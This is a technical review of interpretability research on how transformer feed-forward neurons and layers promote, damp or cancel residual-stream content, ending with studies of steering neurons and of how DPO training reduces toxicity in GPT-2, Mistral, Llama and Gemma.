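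Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of twelve gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi. In every model, the median cosine between the linear input vector and the value vector was positive in the early layers and negative in the last layers. Enrichment neurons dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers tended toward depletion. A negative median means that more than half of a layer's neurons have a negative cosine, but most of the layer's neurons may still not pass the threshold for depletion.

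They suggest that enrichment helps the model recall facts. An early neuron might respond to "Ireland" and write something related, such as "Dublin". The two directions are similar enough to count as enrichment, but the neuron adds new information instead of amplifying what it read. Depletion neurons might then clean up the residual stream before the final prediction, which would fit elimination in late layers. Both explanations are hypotheses that can't be tested with the cosines alone.

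In *Weakening Neurons* (2026), Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues also sort gated neurons by cosine thresholds, using mismatched pairs of weights as a comparison. They argue that weakening neurons have an unusually large influence.

### Opposed weights in models without gates

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measured the same relationship in models with ordinary GELU neurons. They trained models with 29 million, 124 million and 405 million parameters and examined released models, including GPT-2, Pythia and the gated OLMo-1B. For each neuron, they found the direction in the residual stream that would increase its coefficient fastest, averaged it over sample text, and took its dot product with the neuron's value vector. A neuron with a negative dot product, which they call opposed, writes against the direction that activates it, while one with a positive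 dot product amplifies that direction.

In the 405-million-parameter model, 83.2% of neurons were opposed, compared with half before training. Among the sixteen neurons in each layer with the largest dot products, positive or negative, 98.5% were opposed. Amplifying neurons appeared in this group only in the last two layers, and in OLMo-1B only in the last layer.

Smaller models with four to twelve layers had a similar pattern when Oh and colleagues used only the weights. The share of amplifying neurons rose from almost none in the early layers to between a quarter and a half in the second half of the network. (The first layer of the twelve-layer models was an exception.)

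Opposed weights develop early in training and depend on the structure of language. In the released GPT-2 models, the strongest neurons of each interior layer became opposed within a few hundred training steps, while the relationship was still weak. When Oh and colleagues trained small models on the same web text with the tokens in random order, the strongest neurons showed no clear tendency in either direction, so word frequencies alone don't produce the effect. They don't explain which property of ordered text produces it, or why training settles on this arrangement.

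A layer full of opposed neurons reduces much of what it reads, but this doesn't necessarily eliminate any token. Suppose the stream gives "cow" a logit of 8.0 and "dog" 7.5, and a layer removes a tenth of both. The logits become 7.2 and 6.75, so "cow" is still ahead. To eliminate "cow" as the top token, the layer would have to lower its logit by over 0.5 more than it lowers the logit of "dog".

Most opposed neurons have little direct effect on tokens. Oh and colleagues examined every neuron in the three training runs of their largest model and counted how many moved the next-token logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two. Only one neuron in twelve did, and five out of six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven in ten neurons fell short of the threshold and wrote against their own input direction, and neurons in later layers responded to what they had written.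 The count shows that few neurons are well described by their top tokens, though the small effects of the other eleven in twelve could still add up to influence the prediction.

Flipping the opposed value vectors moved the model's output toward common tokens, so opposed neurons may help suppress those tokens. But a damaged model might fall back on common tokens for other reasons, and Gupta and colleagues found that early predictions already favor them heavily.

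### Why activation frequencies matter

The two studies of input and output weights seem to disagree about which layers strengthen and which weaken. Gerstner and Schütze found strengthening in the early-middle layers and weakening late, whereas Oh and colleagues found weakening through most of the network and some strengthening near the end. One study examined gated models and the other mostly ungated ones, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because both included OLMo-1B. In OLMo-1B's first layers, the weights suggest strengthening, but the measure that accounts for activations shows that these layers mostly subtract what they read. In its last layer, the median cosine suggests weakening, but the strongest neurons amplify.

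The likely reason is that a gated neuron's effect depends on the gate as well as the weights. Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, so a closed gate reverses the sign of the coefficient. A strengthening neuron then subtracts a little of what it reads, an effect that Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found across ten gated models. (They call a neuron strengthening whenever the dot product of its weights is positive, so their class includes many neurons below Gerstner and Schütze's threshold.)

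The numbers below are for an invented strengthening neuron whose linear reading of the stream is always 2.

| Gate | Gate reading | Swish of the gate reading | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| Closed | −1 | −0.27 | −0.54 |

If the gate is open on 10% of tokens, the average coefficient is about +0.09, so the neuron strengthens the direction on average. If the gate is open on only 5% of tokens, the same weights give an average of about −0.23, so the neuron weakens the direction on average. The label still describes the neuron's largest updates, which are the most likely to change a prediction by themselves, but it can be wrong about the neuron's average effect.

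A real case is the OLMo-7B neuron for "again", which raises that word when its gate is slightly closed. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded its activations on 45,734 texts. Under that paper's sign convention, both of the neuron's input vectors point away from "again" and its value vector points toward it, so its weights make it a depletion neuron. The similarity between the input vectors also suggests that the two readings should usually have the same sign, which would make most strong coefficients positive.

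Instead, the coefficient was often negative, and in many of those cases the next token was an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The largest positive coefficients had no obvious pattern. The clearest pattern was in the much smaller negative updates, which raise "again", the word that this neuron supposedly depletes. A search through the neuron's strongest activations would have missed them.

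Weights are more reliable in ungated models. In the GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained at the two larger sizes, the sign computed from weights alone matched the sign computed with activations included for 96% to 99% of neurons. But the weights don't show how much each neuron matters. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the frequently active neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia have nearly opposite input and output weights. Counting all neurons equally would therefore underestimate how much subtraction happens on a typical token.

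### Late suppression and the 2022 exception

The increase in suppression neurons near the end of GPT-2 is consistent with an exception that Geva and colleagues reported to their 2022 claim that feed-forward layers mainly promote tokens. They found that some dominant sub-updates strongly lowered the leading token's score in the last two layers of a GPT-2 with the same number of layers and neurons as the one Gurnee and colleagues studied. Suppression neurons are a plausible source of some of those reductions. The increase also doesn't conflict with the results for earlier layers, where prediction neurons are more common than suppression neurons.

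Suppression neurons are also consistent with the 2022 scores for losing tokens, where individual sub-updates often lowered a token while others raised it by about as much. A few suppression neurons among thousands of others could produce this result. We can tell little about their total effect from their number unless we also know how often they are active. For example, if a layer has 100 suppression neurons that are each active on 0.1% of tokens and 20 prediction neurons that are each active on 2%, a token activates on average 0.1 suppression neurons and 0.4 prediction neurons.

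The exception limits the claim, though, because about a third of GPT-2's predictions settle in the last layer. Geva and colleagues' suggestion that the strong negative scores leave the top of the ranking unchanged holds if a suppression neuron lowers all the leading candidates together, as when the two most likely tokens are both years. But if "1970" had a probability of 50% and "the" had 40%, lowering every year by one logit would put "the" in first place. That would be elimination by any of the definitions used so far.

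Gurnee and colleagues' labels do not show how often this happens. Oskin's count for GPT-2 does include the last layer, and Oskin found no sign that components single out the losing candidate over other likely tokens. This is consistent with neurons lowering a whole class of plausible tokens, including the winner when it belongs to that class. However, Oskin tested only confident predictions, while suppression neurons seem to fire when the model is uncertain. The cases in which they are most likely to change the winner are therefore largely unmeasured.

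## Whether one layer rejects what the previous layer wrote

Many neurons write against the direction that activates them. Similarly, in several families of language models, each transformer layer partly cancels what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Most of this cancellation seems to come from a general tendency to shrink whatever is in the stream, rather than from each layer eliminating the previous layer's wrong candidates. The shrinking affects useful and harmful content about equally.

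### Cancellation between adjacent layers

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between the writes of every pair of layers in a model, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. A layer's write is everything that its attention and feed-forward parts together add to the stream at one token. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, which means that their writes partly cancelled. The cancellation was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern.

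If two consecutive layers write vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.2 between them, the second vector cancels a fifth of the first. But 96% of the second vector's squared length lies in directions orthogonal to the first, so most of what a layer writes does not correct what the previous layer wrote.

Feed-forward layers do most of the cancelling. Their outputs point against both the previous layer's feed-forward output and the attention output just before them. Attention outputs also point against earlier feed-forward outputs, but they tend to align with earlier attention outputs.

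Chance can't explain cosines this negative. Random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations below zero. Real writes are less spread out than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared adjacent layers' writes on different tokens. Those cosines averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is still about three standard deviations below average. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

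These comparisons show that the second layer's write depends on the first layer's, but not that it depends on whether the first layer's write was correct. A layer that always subtracted a fifth of the previous layer's write would differ from chance just as much.

### The case for propose-and-reject

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, whose attention can gather more context, removes the irrelevant ones. They call this the propose-and-reject hypothesis. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the two wrong ones. They say they did not test the hypothesis explicitly, but several of their findings fit it.

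Cancellation is more frequent on tokens whose meaning depends on context. In 79,000 tokens of text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, a newline had an average of 12.4 adjacent pairs of layers with a cosine below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had high counts. The count also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text, as one would expect if layers used context to reject candidates.

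When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's write, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the write, the next layer tended to write in the missing direction instead. The opposition is therefore a response to the write, not a side effect of both layers reacting to the same text.

Their best evidence for selectivity comes from the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the layer responds to small changes in its input. They averaged this matrix with its transpose, which keeps the part of the response that points along or against the change. Each eigenvector of the result is a direction in the stream, and its eigenvalue is the layer's response along that direction. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer removes the whole change, 0 means it leaves the change alone, and +0.5 means it adds half as much again.

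In 50 cases of cancellation, the eigenvalues of the fifty eigenvectors that carried the largest parts of the previous write formed two clusters, one near −1 and one near +0.5. A layer that shrank everything by the same fraction would produce a single cluster, so the next layer seems to remove some parts of the write and reinforce others. This is evidence of selection, but the eigenvalues don't show whether the removed parts were wrong.

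Patrawala and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation. Normalization hides the stream's length from each layer, so one layer could write too much and the next could correct the excess. They think this can't fully explain the cancellation because it persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which apply normalization differently.

### Attention write, co-writing and damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested propose-and-reject by calculating what the next layer would have written if the previous layer's write had been missing. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the previous write, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ the vector of length 1 in the same direction, $\mathbf{a}$ the next layer's attention output, and $\mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x})$ its feed-forward output for the input $\mathbf{x}$. They split the next layer's write along $\mathbf{v}$ into three parts, each measured as a fraction of the length of $\mathbf{v}$:

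$$A = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{v}} \cdot \mathbf{a}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}, \qquad C = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{v}} \cdot \mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v})}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}, \qquad D = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{v}} \cdot \big(\mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}) - \mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x})\big)}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

The attention write $A$ is what attention adds along $\mathbf{v}$. The co-writing $C$ is what the feed-forward layer would add along $\mathbf{v}$ even if $\mathbf{v}$ were absent from its input. The damping $D$ is how much less it adds because $\mathbf{v}$ is present. The term with $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}$ cancels between $C$ and $D$, so the next layer's total write along $\mathbf{v}$ is

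$$A + C - D$$

The next layer cancels some of what the previous layer wrote if damping is larger than attention and co-writing combined. For example, if attention adds 0.05, co-writing adds 0.20 and damping subtracts 0.40, the total is −0.15, so the next layer removes 15% of the previous write.

Before measuring, Dam and Gopalakrishnan excluded the first token, five dimensions of the stream that are large at every token, and each layer's average write. All of these can dominate a cosine without depending much on the text.

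Damping accounts for most of the variation across sixteen models, varying about twice as much as the other two parts together. In OLMo-1B, co-writing changed little during training, while damping grew from 0.004 to 0.304 and the layers began to cancel.

Feed-forward layers also damp older writes. In the ten gated models, they damped a write from two layers back at 90% to 95% of the rate for the previous layer's write, even though the cosine two layers apart was close to zero. By then, the layer in between has often removed part of the write and attention adds more along it, so the three parts nearly balance. Cancellation can be concentrated in adjacent layers even if no layer specifically targets the previous layer's write, though Patrawala and colleagues took this concentration as support for propose-and-reject.

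### Replacing the write with other vectors

If a layer opposes a write because of its content, it should damp that write much more than a vector without the content. Dam and Gopalakrishnan therefore replaced the previous layer's write in a layer's input with other vectors of the same length and reran the layer. They calculated how much cancellation would remain if the layer damped the real write only as much as the replacement.

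The table shows the calculation for random directions in two models. "Written anyway" is what the whole layer writes along $\mathbf{v}$ when its input does not contain $\mathbf{v}$.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Written anyway | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Damping of the real write | 0.502 | 0.169 |
| Damping of a random direction | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| Actual cancellation | 0.245 | 0.043 |
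| Cancellation at the random rate | 0.172 | 0.017 |
| Share that remains | 70% | 40% |

In the six models with clear cancellation (average cosines between −0.13 and −0.22), 55% to 70% of the cancellation remained with random directions. More than half of the cancellation therefore requires no information about what the previous layer wrote.

Most of the rest depends on the directions in which the previous layer usually writes. Dam and Gopalakrishnan drew random vectors with the same covariance as that layer's writes, so they lay in the same part of the stream but carried no particular token's content. Across the six models, 88% to 102% of the cancellation remained with these vectors, and 87% to 99% remained with writes taken from other documents. So at most about an eighth of the cancellation was specific to what the previous layer had written at that token.

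The results are less clear in models that cancel weakly. Dam and Gopalakrishnan claim that most of the cancellation is not specific to the write. Before running the test, they decided that this claim would be refuted if more than half of the cancellation disappeared with one of two replacements: random directions, or the draws from a nearby layer's writes that least resembled the previous layer's. This had to happen in at least half of all the models or in three of the four weakly cancelling ones. The results met the second condition, because Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini all lost more than half of their cancellation. The fourth weak model, TinyLlama-1.1B, did not cancel in this test.

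The claim therefore does not hold for gated models in general under the rule they had set. Two of the three results are within the margin of error, and an earlier version of the comparison that matched the vectors less closely did not meet the criterion. The table also shows why weak models are more likely to meet it. Both models damp the real write about 17% to 18% more than a random direction, but in Llama-2-7B the damping barely exceeds what the layer writes anyway, so the same relative difference removes a much larger share of the cancellation.

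The results from the three weak models don't support propose-and-reject either. In each model, the next layer damped random draws from the previous layer's writes more than it damped the real write. We would expect the opposite if the layer were rejecting the real write's content.

The damping of the previous layer's usual directions seems to depend little on how well a write fits the context, though it could still be described as a standing rejection of what that layer usually writes. If the damping were a response to poor fit, it should be stronger when the write fits the context poorly. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared the quarter of contexts with the most surprising next tokens to the quarter with the least surprising ones. In five of the six clearly cancelling models, the damping in excess of that for a random direction differed between the two groups by at most 4% of the cancellation,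 and in OLMo-1B it differed by 10%. An artificial rejector that removed a quarter of each write in the worse-fitting half of the contexts would have produced a difference of 100% to 190%.

The two clusters of eigenvalues also appear when the write comes from another token in the same document. Using the same model and texts as Patrawala and colleagues, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 37% of the eigenvalues for a token's own write were below −0.75 and 29% were above +0.25. For a write from another token, the shares were 41% and 16%. The strong negative responses are therefore not specific to the token's own write, but the positive ones partly are, which suggests that the layer reinforces a write that belongs at that token more than it rejects one that doesn't.

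These results depend somewhat on excluding those averages and dimensions. With the raw activations, the finding for random directions held in five of the six clearly cancelling models, and the finding for draws from the previous layer's writes held in four.

However, layers do not treat all directions alike. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) modeled how strongly a language model responds to a disturbance in its activations, after splitting the disturbance into directions that probably represent features. A disturbance concentrated in one such direction had more effect than an equally long one spread over many. This suggests that models suppress diffuse noise but let distinct features through, which would tend to protect a clearly proposed token whether or not it was correct.

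### Harmful and helpful parts of the same write

A layer could also treat whole writes alike but remove the harmful parts of each one. The feed-forward part of a write is a sum of sub-updates. Dam and Gopalakrishnan labeled each sub-update harmful if adding a little of it increases the model's prediction loss, and helpful if it reduces the loss. They checked the labels by setting the most harmful 2% of sub-updates to their average values, which lowered the loss. Doing the same to the most helpful 2% raised it.

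In seven models, harmful sub-updates made up 34% to 40% of what a feed-forward layer wrote. The next feed-forward layer damped them at 98% to 102% of the rate at which it damped helpful ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two.

To check that the test could detect rejection, the researchers added an artificial rejector to the models. It removed a quarter of the stream's component along each of the 64 most harmful sub-updates at a token, and the test detected it in all seven models. The differences in the unmodified models were no larger than those a rejector would produce by removing 0.6% of each harmful sub-update, or 6.4% in OLMo-1B.

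A layer could also damp everything equally and still select, by adding back the helpful parts through co-writing. In two models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the next layer's entire write along the harmful and helpful sub-updates and found that it opposed both by about the same amount. In Llama-3.2-1B, they also split the write into the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the next layer again damped harmful and helpful features almost equally.

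A sub-update that raises the logit of a wrong token usually increases the loss, so most such sub-updates should count as harmful. If the next layer selectively removed them, harmful sub-updates should be damped more than others. The test does not cover elimination by layers after the next one, or elimination of tokens that the previous layer did not promote.

### How closed gates produce damping

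The damping in gated models comes mainly from neurons with closed gates. Swish (also called SiLU) is slightly negative for these neurons, with a minimum of −0.28 at a gate reading of about −1.28.

Suppose a strengthening neuron's linear input vector and value vector are both the unit vector $\mathbf{r}$. Its gate reading is −1.28 whatever the previous layer writes along $\mathbf{r}$, and the stream already contains 0.5 of $\mathbf{r}$. The table shows what the neuron does if the previous layer adds nothing along $\mathbf{r}$, adds 1, or subtracts 1. For simplicity, it ignores normalization.

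| Previous layer's write along $\mathbf{r}$ | Linear reading | Neuron's coefficient | Change caused by the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.14 | none |
| +1 | 1.5 | −0.42 | −0.28 |
| −1 | −0.5 | +0.14 | +0.28 |

The neuron removes 28% of the previous layer's write in both directions. If $\mathbf{r}$ points toward the token "million", for instance, the neuron weakens a write that favors "million" as much as one that opposes it, whether or not "million" is correct.

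Real neurons' input and output vectors are much less aligned, so each neuron contributes far less damping. But 62% to 83% of the gates are closed at a typical token, and 53% to 91% of the neurons are strengthening by Dam and Gopalakrishnan's definition, so the small contributions add up. In all ten gated models, closed strengthening neurons accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping of the previous write. The share can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons amplify the previous write, which offsets some of the damping.

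A single closed gate can still have a selective effect. In Gerstner and Schütze's "review" example, when a verb is slightly unlikely, the conditional enrichment neuron's gate is slightly closed, so the neuron weakens "review" instead of strengthening it. This would be a sensible way to eliminate "review" as a verb. However, the tests of harmful and helpful sub-updates suggest that such cases do not make the whole layer reject selectively.

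Closed gates cause some damping, but GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have no gates, and their damping comes from active neurons whose value vectors oppose their input weights. Oh and colleagues independently found that feed-forward layers damp most directions in the ungated models they trained. Through most of their 405-million-parameter model, negative eigenvalues accounted for over 90% of the squared eigenvalues of the symmetrized Jacobian. Randomly reassigning the value vectors among a layer's neurons reduced the share to about half, so the damping depends on how training pairs value vectors with input weights. Much of it comes from neurons that respond to each other's value vectors, which makes it a property of the layer as a whole.

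### Removing the negative part of the gate

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested the mechanism by setting Swish to zero for negative inputs, first in one feed-forward layer at a time, while keeping the stream entering that layer unchanged. In Llama-3.2-1B, the damping fell from 0.497 to −0.032, and the cosine with the previous write rose from −0.222 to +0.032. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the cosine rose from −0.184 to −0.029. As a control, they switched off randomly chosen open gates, which made the cancellation stronger in both models.

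This confirms where the damping comes from, but further training might restore it. To test this, they continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the negative part of Swish to zero. The damping did not return. The final cosine was +0.021, compared with −0.170 for a copy trained the same way with the ordinary activation. For Llama-3.2-1B, the corresponding values were +0.148 and −0.181.

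The modified models predicted text less well than the copies. Their losses were 0.165 and 0.341 higher, which means the probability they gave the correct token was typically about 15% and 29% lower. To check whether this drop in accuracy had itself removed the cancellation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained two other versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B that lost about as much accuracy but kept the negative part of Swish. Both still cancelled, with cosines of −0.175 and −0.218.

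Training from scratch gave more mixed results. In a small 16-layer model, the ordinary gated version cancelled weakly in all three training runs, with cosines from −0.026 to −0.031. Without the negative part of Swish, only one of four runs cancelled. In these models, other mechanisms restored 18% to 37% of the damping. The ordinary gated models did not cancel under two other training recipes. In a public pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the one with ReLU gates, which have no negative part, was closer to cancelling than the one with Swish gates. Closed gates therefore explain the cancellation in the released models better than they predict whether a new model will cancel.

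A model can evidently predict text without adjacent layers cancelling, so it does not need this cancellation to choose between tokens. The higher loss shows that the negative part of Swish helped the trained models, but not how. It may have helped to eliminate some tokens, or later layers may have come to rely on a damped residual stream.

### What happens to the tokens a layer proposes

Unlike cancellation, which concerns the whole stream, token elimination concerns only the directions that affect particular logits. Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined these directions separately in seven models. For each write, they found the 10, 50 or 200 tokens whose final logits it raised most. Among these tokens, they compared those that ended outside the model's top 100 with those that ended in its top 10.

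The next layer damped unsuccessful proposals 0.94 to 1.01 times as much as successful ones, whereas a layer that eliminated unsuccessful proposals would be expected to damp them more. Only 0.7% to 2.9% of a write's squared length lay in the directions of the unsuccessful tokens' logits, so rejecting those tokens could account for at most 0.55% of the damping.

The 0.55% limit shows that cancellation is not mainly token elimination, but elimination could still matter, because a small part of the stream can determine which of two close candidates the model predicts. The nearly equal damping is better evidence against elimination, although it comes from only six positions in each of eight documents.

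In another comparison, Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured damping along the unembedding vectors of tokens that fit the context and tokens that did not. In three models, the feed-forward layer damped the unsuitable tokens slightly more, by 4%, 6% and 14%. Suppose a write raises two tokens' logits by 1 each, and the next layer damps the suitable one by 40% and the unsuitable one by 42%. The remaining increases are 0.60 and 0.58, which favors the suitable token by only 0.02 logits.

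Dam and Gopalakrishnan also restored the part of the previous layer's write that a feed-forward layer had erased. Restoring it right after that layer increased the loss 1.3 to 3.5 times as much as adding an equally large vector along another document's write, so erasing it helps the model. Restoring it at the end of the network, where it could affect the logits only directly, increased the loss far less, about as much as the unrelated vector. If the erased part had mainly been support for wrong tokens, restoring it there should have been especially harmful. Most of the benefit of erasing it seems to come from what later layers do with the residual stream.

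### Erasure inferred from the residual stream

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared what each layer writes with the entire residual stream it is added to, rather than with what the previous layer wrote. They interpreted a negative cosine similarity as the layer erasing features, a positive one as strengthening them, and zero as writing something new.

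In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten math problems, the cosine was near zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. It was then largely negative until the middle of the network, where it abruptly turned positive. Csordás and colleagues conclude that most of the first half of the network tends to erase information and the second half strengthens existing features. The layers with negative cosines overlap with those where Patrawala and colleagues found the most cancellation.

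A layer can erase in this sense without evaluating what it removes. In the closed-gate example, the neuron wrote −0.14 against the 0.5 already in the stream, even when the previous layer added nothing. Many such neurons could produce a negative cosine with the stream. Csordás and colleagues also note that features may share directions, and that a layer can erase old features while writing new ones that don't affect the cosine.

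The cosine is a poor measure of token elimination because it captures the part of a write that lies along the stream. That part changes only the stream's length, which the final normalization undoes, so it does not lower the leading token relative to other tokens unless other writes then change their relative scores. For the same reason, a positive cosine in the second half of the layers does not show that those layers promote the winning token.

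The erasing layers are also unlikely to mainly remove tokens that compete in the final prediction, because they come too early. In the same model, the top five tokens read from the stream began to resemble the final top five only around the midpoint, where the cosine turned positive. Earlier layers may still remove initial guesses, such as the token just read.

Other models show the late strengthening more consistently than the earlier erasure. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) examined models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, GPT-2 and Pythia families and found that writes were generally almost perpendicular to the residual stream in the middle layers and increasingly aligned with it in later layers. Phi-1 was the main exception and showed the opposite trend.

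## Experiments that activate or remove neurons

Researchers can also test promotion and elimination by fixing some neurons' coefficients or removing components, then observing how the model's output changes. The results are harder to interpret than they look, because a model can respond to activation changes that rarely occur in its normal operation, and removing a component also changes the outputs of later layers.

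### Activating non-toxic value vectors

Geva and colleagues tried such an intervention in their 2022 paper, reasoning that if feed-forward layers work by promotion, activating neurons that promote harmless words should make toxic text less likely. They took less than five minutes to search the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors for words such as "safe" and "peace" and pick ten vectors. One promotes "thanks" and "congratulations", and another promotes "peaceful", "calm" and "trustworthy".

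The researchers fixed the coefficients of these ten neurons at 3, a fairly high value for this model, and had it continue 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. An automatic grader, the Perspective API, judged the continuations. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
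|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten automatically graded vectors | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not given |

For the automatic selection, the researchers graded each vector's top 30 tokens for toxicity and drew ten vectors at random from those with very low scores. These vectors reduced toxic continuations by only 10%, compared with 47% for the hand-picked ones. The comparison suggests that the hand-picked vectors worked through the words they promote and not just by disturbing the model. It also means that promoting ten arbitrary sets of harmless words is not enough for a large reduction.

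The experiment shows that promotion can steer GPT-2's output, but it is weak evidence that GPT-2 normally works by promotion. Raising the logits of "thanks" and "peaceful" lowers the probability of every other token, including the toxic ones, and would do so even in a model whose own feed-forward layers worked entirely by elimination. The hand-picked vectors may also have given toxic tokens negative scores, which a list of top tokens would not show. Most of the vectors are several layers before the end, so later layers could have responded to them.

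The paper does not include the natural comparison, which would have been to lower the coefficients of toxic value vectors. Its two baselines do eliminate words, but at the output. Self-debiasing lowers the probability of words that a toxic instruction would make more likely, and the word filter sets the logits of banned words to minus infinity. Their weaker results are therefore little evidence of what would happen if individual neurons suppressed toxic words.

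### Subtracting toxic value vectors

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, came close to running the missing comparison on a GPT-2 of the same size. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, to recognize toxic comments. The probe's weights form a vector that points toward toxicity, and the researchers looked for the value vectors most similar to it. One of the most toxic, in layer 19, promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". They then subtracted a fixed multiple of a toxic vector from the last layer's residual stream while the model generated text.

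| Change to GPT-2 | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the layer-19 value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the main direction shared by 128 toxic value vectors | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| Subtract the probe vector | 0.245 | 23.6 |

These reductions of 33% to 46% are close to the 47% that Geva and colleagues achieved by promoting tokens, and perplexity rose by about half as much as in their experiment. The comparison is rough because one study averages toxicity scores and the other counts continuations above a toxicity threshold.

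Results on individual prompts look like the veto that Geva and colleagues conjectured in 2020. After "You are such a piece of", GPT-2's top token was a swear word and its second was "work". When Lee and colleagues subtracted the layer-19 vector, the two swapped places. Because "work" was already a strong candidate, lowering the swear word was enough to put it first.

Suppressing toxic words steers GPT-2 about as well as promoting harmless ones, so the success of either intervention can't show which mechanism the unmodified model uses.

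### How preference training reduces toxicity

Training can also make a model less toxic, and the model's own neurons then produce the change. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt. It rewards the model for making the preferred continuation more likely and the other less likely than they were under the original model. Lee and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

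DPO hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. The training did change how strongly the toxic neurons activated. On 295 prompts after which GPT-2 had predicted a particular swear word, the layers that raised the word's probability most were all feed-forward layers, and they raised it far less after DPO.

Lee and colleagues traced this to many small changes in earlier feed-forward layers, which together shift the residual stream so that it activates the toxic neurons less. Most value vectors in those layers moved in the opposite direction from the shift. But inactive GELU neurons have slightly negative coefficients, which reverse the change, so thousands of them each push the stream slightly in the direction of the shift.

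On this account, toxic words become less likely because the neurons that promote them weaken, not because other neurons eliminate them. To support this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which brought toxicity back to 0.458 without raising perplexity. This shows that the toxic neurons still work. But a tenfold increase could overpower almost any other change DPO made, so the result doesn't show that weaker toxic neurons caused most of the original reduction in toxicity.

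In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of DPO's effect comes from changes in the activations of toxic neurons. They took the original model and set these neurons to their average activations after DPO. Doing this for the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B, so most of the reduction must come from elsewhere.

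Yang and colleagues found that the change was spread over the whole model. Between 52% and 58% of all feed-forward neurons shifted away from toxicity, as measured along the probe vector, and the rest shifted toward it. The researchers sorted the neurons that shifted away into four groups, by whether the value vector pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether its coefficient was positive or negative before training. The two together determine whether the neuron's output pointed toward or away from toxicity.

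| Value vector points | Coefficient before DPO | What the neuron writes | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| toward toxicity | positive | toxic | weaker toxic write |
| away from toxicity | negative | toxic | weaker toxic write |
| toward toxicity | negative | opposing | stronger opposing write |
| away from toxicity | positive | opposing | stronger opposing write |

The researchers set neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activations, one group after another, in the order of the table. The toxicity scores after the second and fourth groups separate the effect of weaker writing toward toxicity from the effect of stronger writing against it.

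| Model | Drop from weaker toxic writes | Further drop from stronger opposing writes | Share from weaker toxic writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.329 | 0.077 | 81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.151 | 0.077 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.200 | 0.169 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.031 | 0.187 | 14% |

Weaker toxic writes account for more than half of the drop in three of the models. Llama is the exception, but its figure may be an artifact of the order of the steps. The models always generated the top-ranked token, so a change in logits had no effect on the text until another token overtook the leader. For example, a swear word might lead by 2 logits. If weaker toxic writes cut the lead by 1.5 and stronger opposing writes then cut it by another 1, only the second step changes the text, so the whole drop is attributed to it. Llama's four groups contributed about equally when measured along the probe vector,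 which would put the share from weaker toxic writes near half.

The split also covers only the four groups, not DPO's whole effect, because it leaves out the neurons that shifted toward toxicity. Giving the original model only those neurons' new activations made it more toxic, raising GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.853. This is probably why changing the four groups alone reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral.

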